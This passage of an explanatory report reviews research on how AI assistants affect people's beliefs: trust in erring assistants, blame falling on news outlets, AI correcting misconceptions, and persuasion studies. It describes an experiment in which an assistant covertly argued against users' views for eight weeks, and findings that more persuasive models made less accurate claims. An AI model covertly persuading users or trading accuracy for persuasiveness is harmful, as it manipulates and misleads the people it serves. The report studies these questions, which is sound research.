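| 1 (123 students) | One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | One the student had right and was very sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
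| 3 (same group) | One the student had right and was very sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The students trusted the assistant from the beginning rather than gradually gaining confidence in a good one, and their trust fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. Even then, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row changed the minds of 61% of the students who were unsure, though about 40% would have switched by chance because they had so little confidence in their original answers.

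Part of the effect came from the conversation itself. In the third experiment, 42% of students who had a conversation with the assistant adopted its answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line hint from it. In a fourth experiment, AI advisors persuaded 83% of participants, while human advisors persuaded 65%.

On questions they felt sure about, the students were more likely to be persuaded when the assistant was right. In the first conversation, before it had a track record, the assistant persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions they were unsure about, it was as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. This fits the results of Steyvers and Nahar, since people need some knowledge of a subject to notice an error in it.

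The percentages do not carry over to everyday use, because an ordinary chatbot is very different from an assistant that is always wrong and is trying to persuade. The result about feedback probably does carry over, because people mostly ask assistants about things they don't know and may never find out whether an answer about history or politics was right. Rare errors mixed in with good answers would be even harder to learn from.

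None of these experiments showed people two contradictory answers to the same question, so there is very little evidence on whether run-to-run variability lowers trust or people just keep the answer they prefer. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* did mention inconsistent answers as a sign of error.

### When an outlet gets the blame

A false answer can also harm the news outlet it cites. In BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, 35% of UK adults agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. When asked about errors AI had introduced in summarising a story, 23% said that news providers should bear responsibility for content associated with their name.

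The survey recorded opinions about who is to blame but did not measure any loss of trust, and the BBC has an obvious interest in the subject. An experiment could measure the loss by showing some people an answer that attributes a false statement to an outlet, revealing the error, and then asking how much they trust that outlet.

Trust in news has fallen to its lowest level since 2015, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The fall is hard to attribute to chatbots, since nine people in ten do not use them for news in a given week. The clearest distrust is of chatbots themselves. In a 2026 Pew survey, about three-quarters of Americans who did not use chatbots gave doubts about accuracy as a reason, and 45% called it a major reason.

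### When conversations with AI correct false beliefs

Assistants can also make people better informed, and the evidence for this is at least as strong as the evidence that they mislead. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, then researched two of these subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell about as much in the chatbot group as in the search group.

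This is one of the most relevant experiments for judging assistants, because it compares them with what people would otherwise have used. However, it covers only well-documented subjects, where both chatbots and search engines have plenty of reliable material, so it does not show what would happen with a breaking story or an obscure person.

Effects are larger when a model is used to correct a particular belief. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a figure cited for comparison in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). If beliefs follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 33rd.

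A model may correct people's inaccurate beliefs without being instructed to. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Americans talked for ten minutes with GPT-4o, which played a typical supporter of the other party. Afterwards, their estimates of that party's views on environmental policy were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a model was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions if they had read that it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation also made people harder to persuade. Making people warier of AI could therefore help protect them from misinformation, but it may also lead them to reject accurate answers.

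### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

A model's ability to correct false beliefs could also let it spread them. The largest study of this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 91,000 conversations, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. The researchers varied the model, its post-training and its strategy, and found that changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

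This combination is worrying, but it does not prove that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that puts as many facts as possible into an argument may run out of true ones. The study also measured people's political attitudes, not whether they came to believe the inaccurate claims.

In most persuasion studies, researchers choose a subject and pay people to discuss it. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a working assistant with web search, recruited registered voters in three US states and let them use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, one group's assistant quietly argued against the person's view of it. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of these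 groups had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would have changed support by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The hidden approach failed largely because the subject seldom arose. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people in that group. The researchers then added suggested questions and economic news to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

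This is strong evidence that a company would find it hard to change political views by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. It is less reassuring about hallucinations, because an invented answer usually concerns the question the user asked and does not need to be worked into the conversation. But unlike the arguments in a persuasion campaign, hallucinations do not all favour the same side, so their effects on political opinion may largely cancel out. Their effects on factual beliefs would not, because people who believe different wrong dates are all still wrong.

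### Why nobody knows the effect on the public's beliefs

The experiments measure how a particular answer or conversation affects the people who receive it. None of these studies measures whether AI has increased or reduced the number of false beliefs the public holds. To estimate that, researchers would also need to know how often people receive true and false answers in ordinary use, how long the resulting beliefs last, and what those people would have believed otherwise.

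Surveys of concern cannot fill the gap, because they record what people fear, and the fear may be mistaken. For example, most Americans believed that false claims online had increased, but Dolezal and colleagues did not find an increase. Surveys that ask whether people have seen false information miss those who were fooled by it, because people can report only what they recognised as false and therefore probably do not believe.

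A better survey would ask a representative sample factual questions year after year and record how they use AI. It would still have to separate the effect of AI from other differences between users and non-users, and it could easily miss a real effect. If 9% of US adults regularly got news from chatbots and one in twenty of them came to believe the same false claim as a result, the share of adults who believe it would rise by less than half a percentage point. That is more than a million people, but a survey of 5,000 would probably not detect the change.
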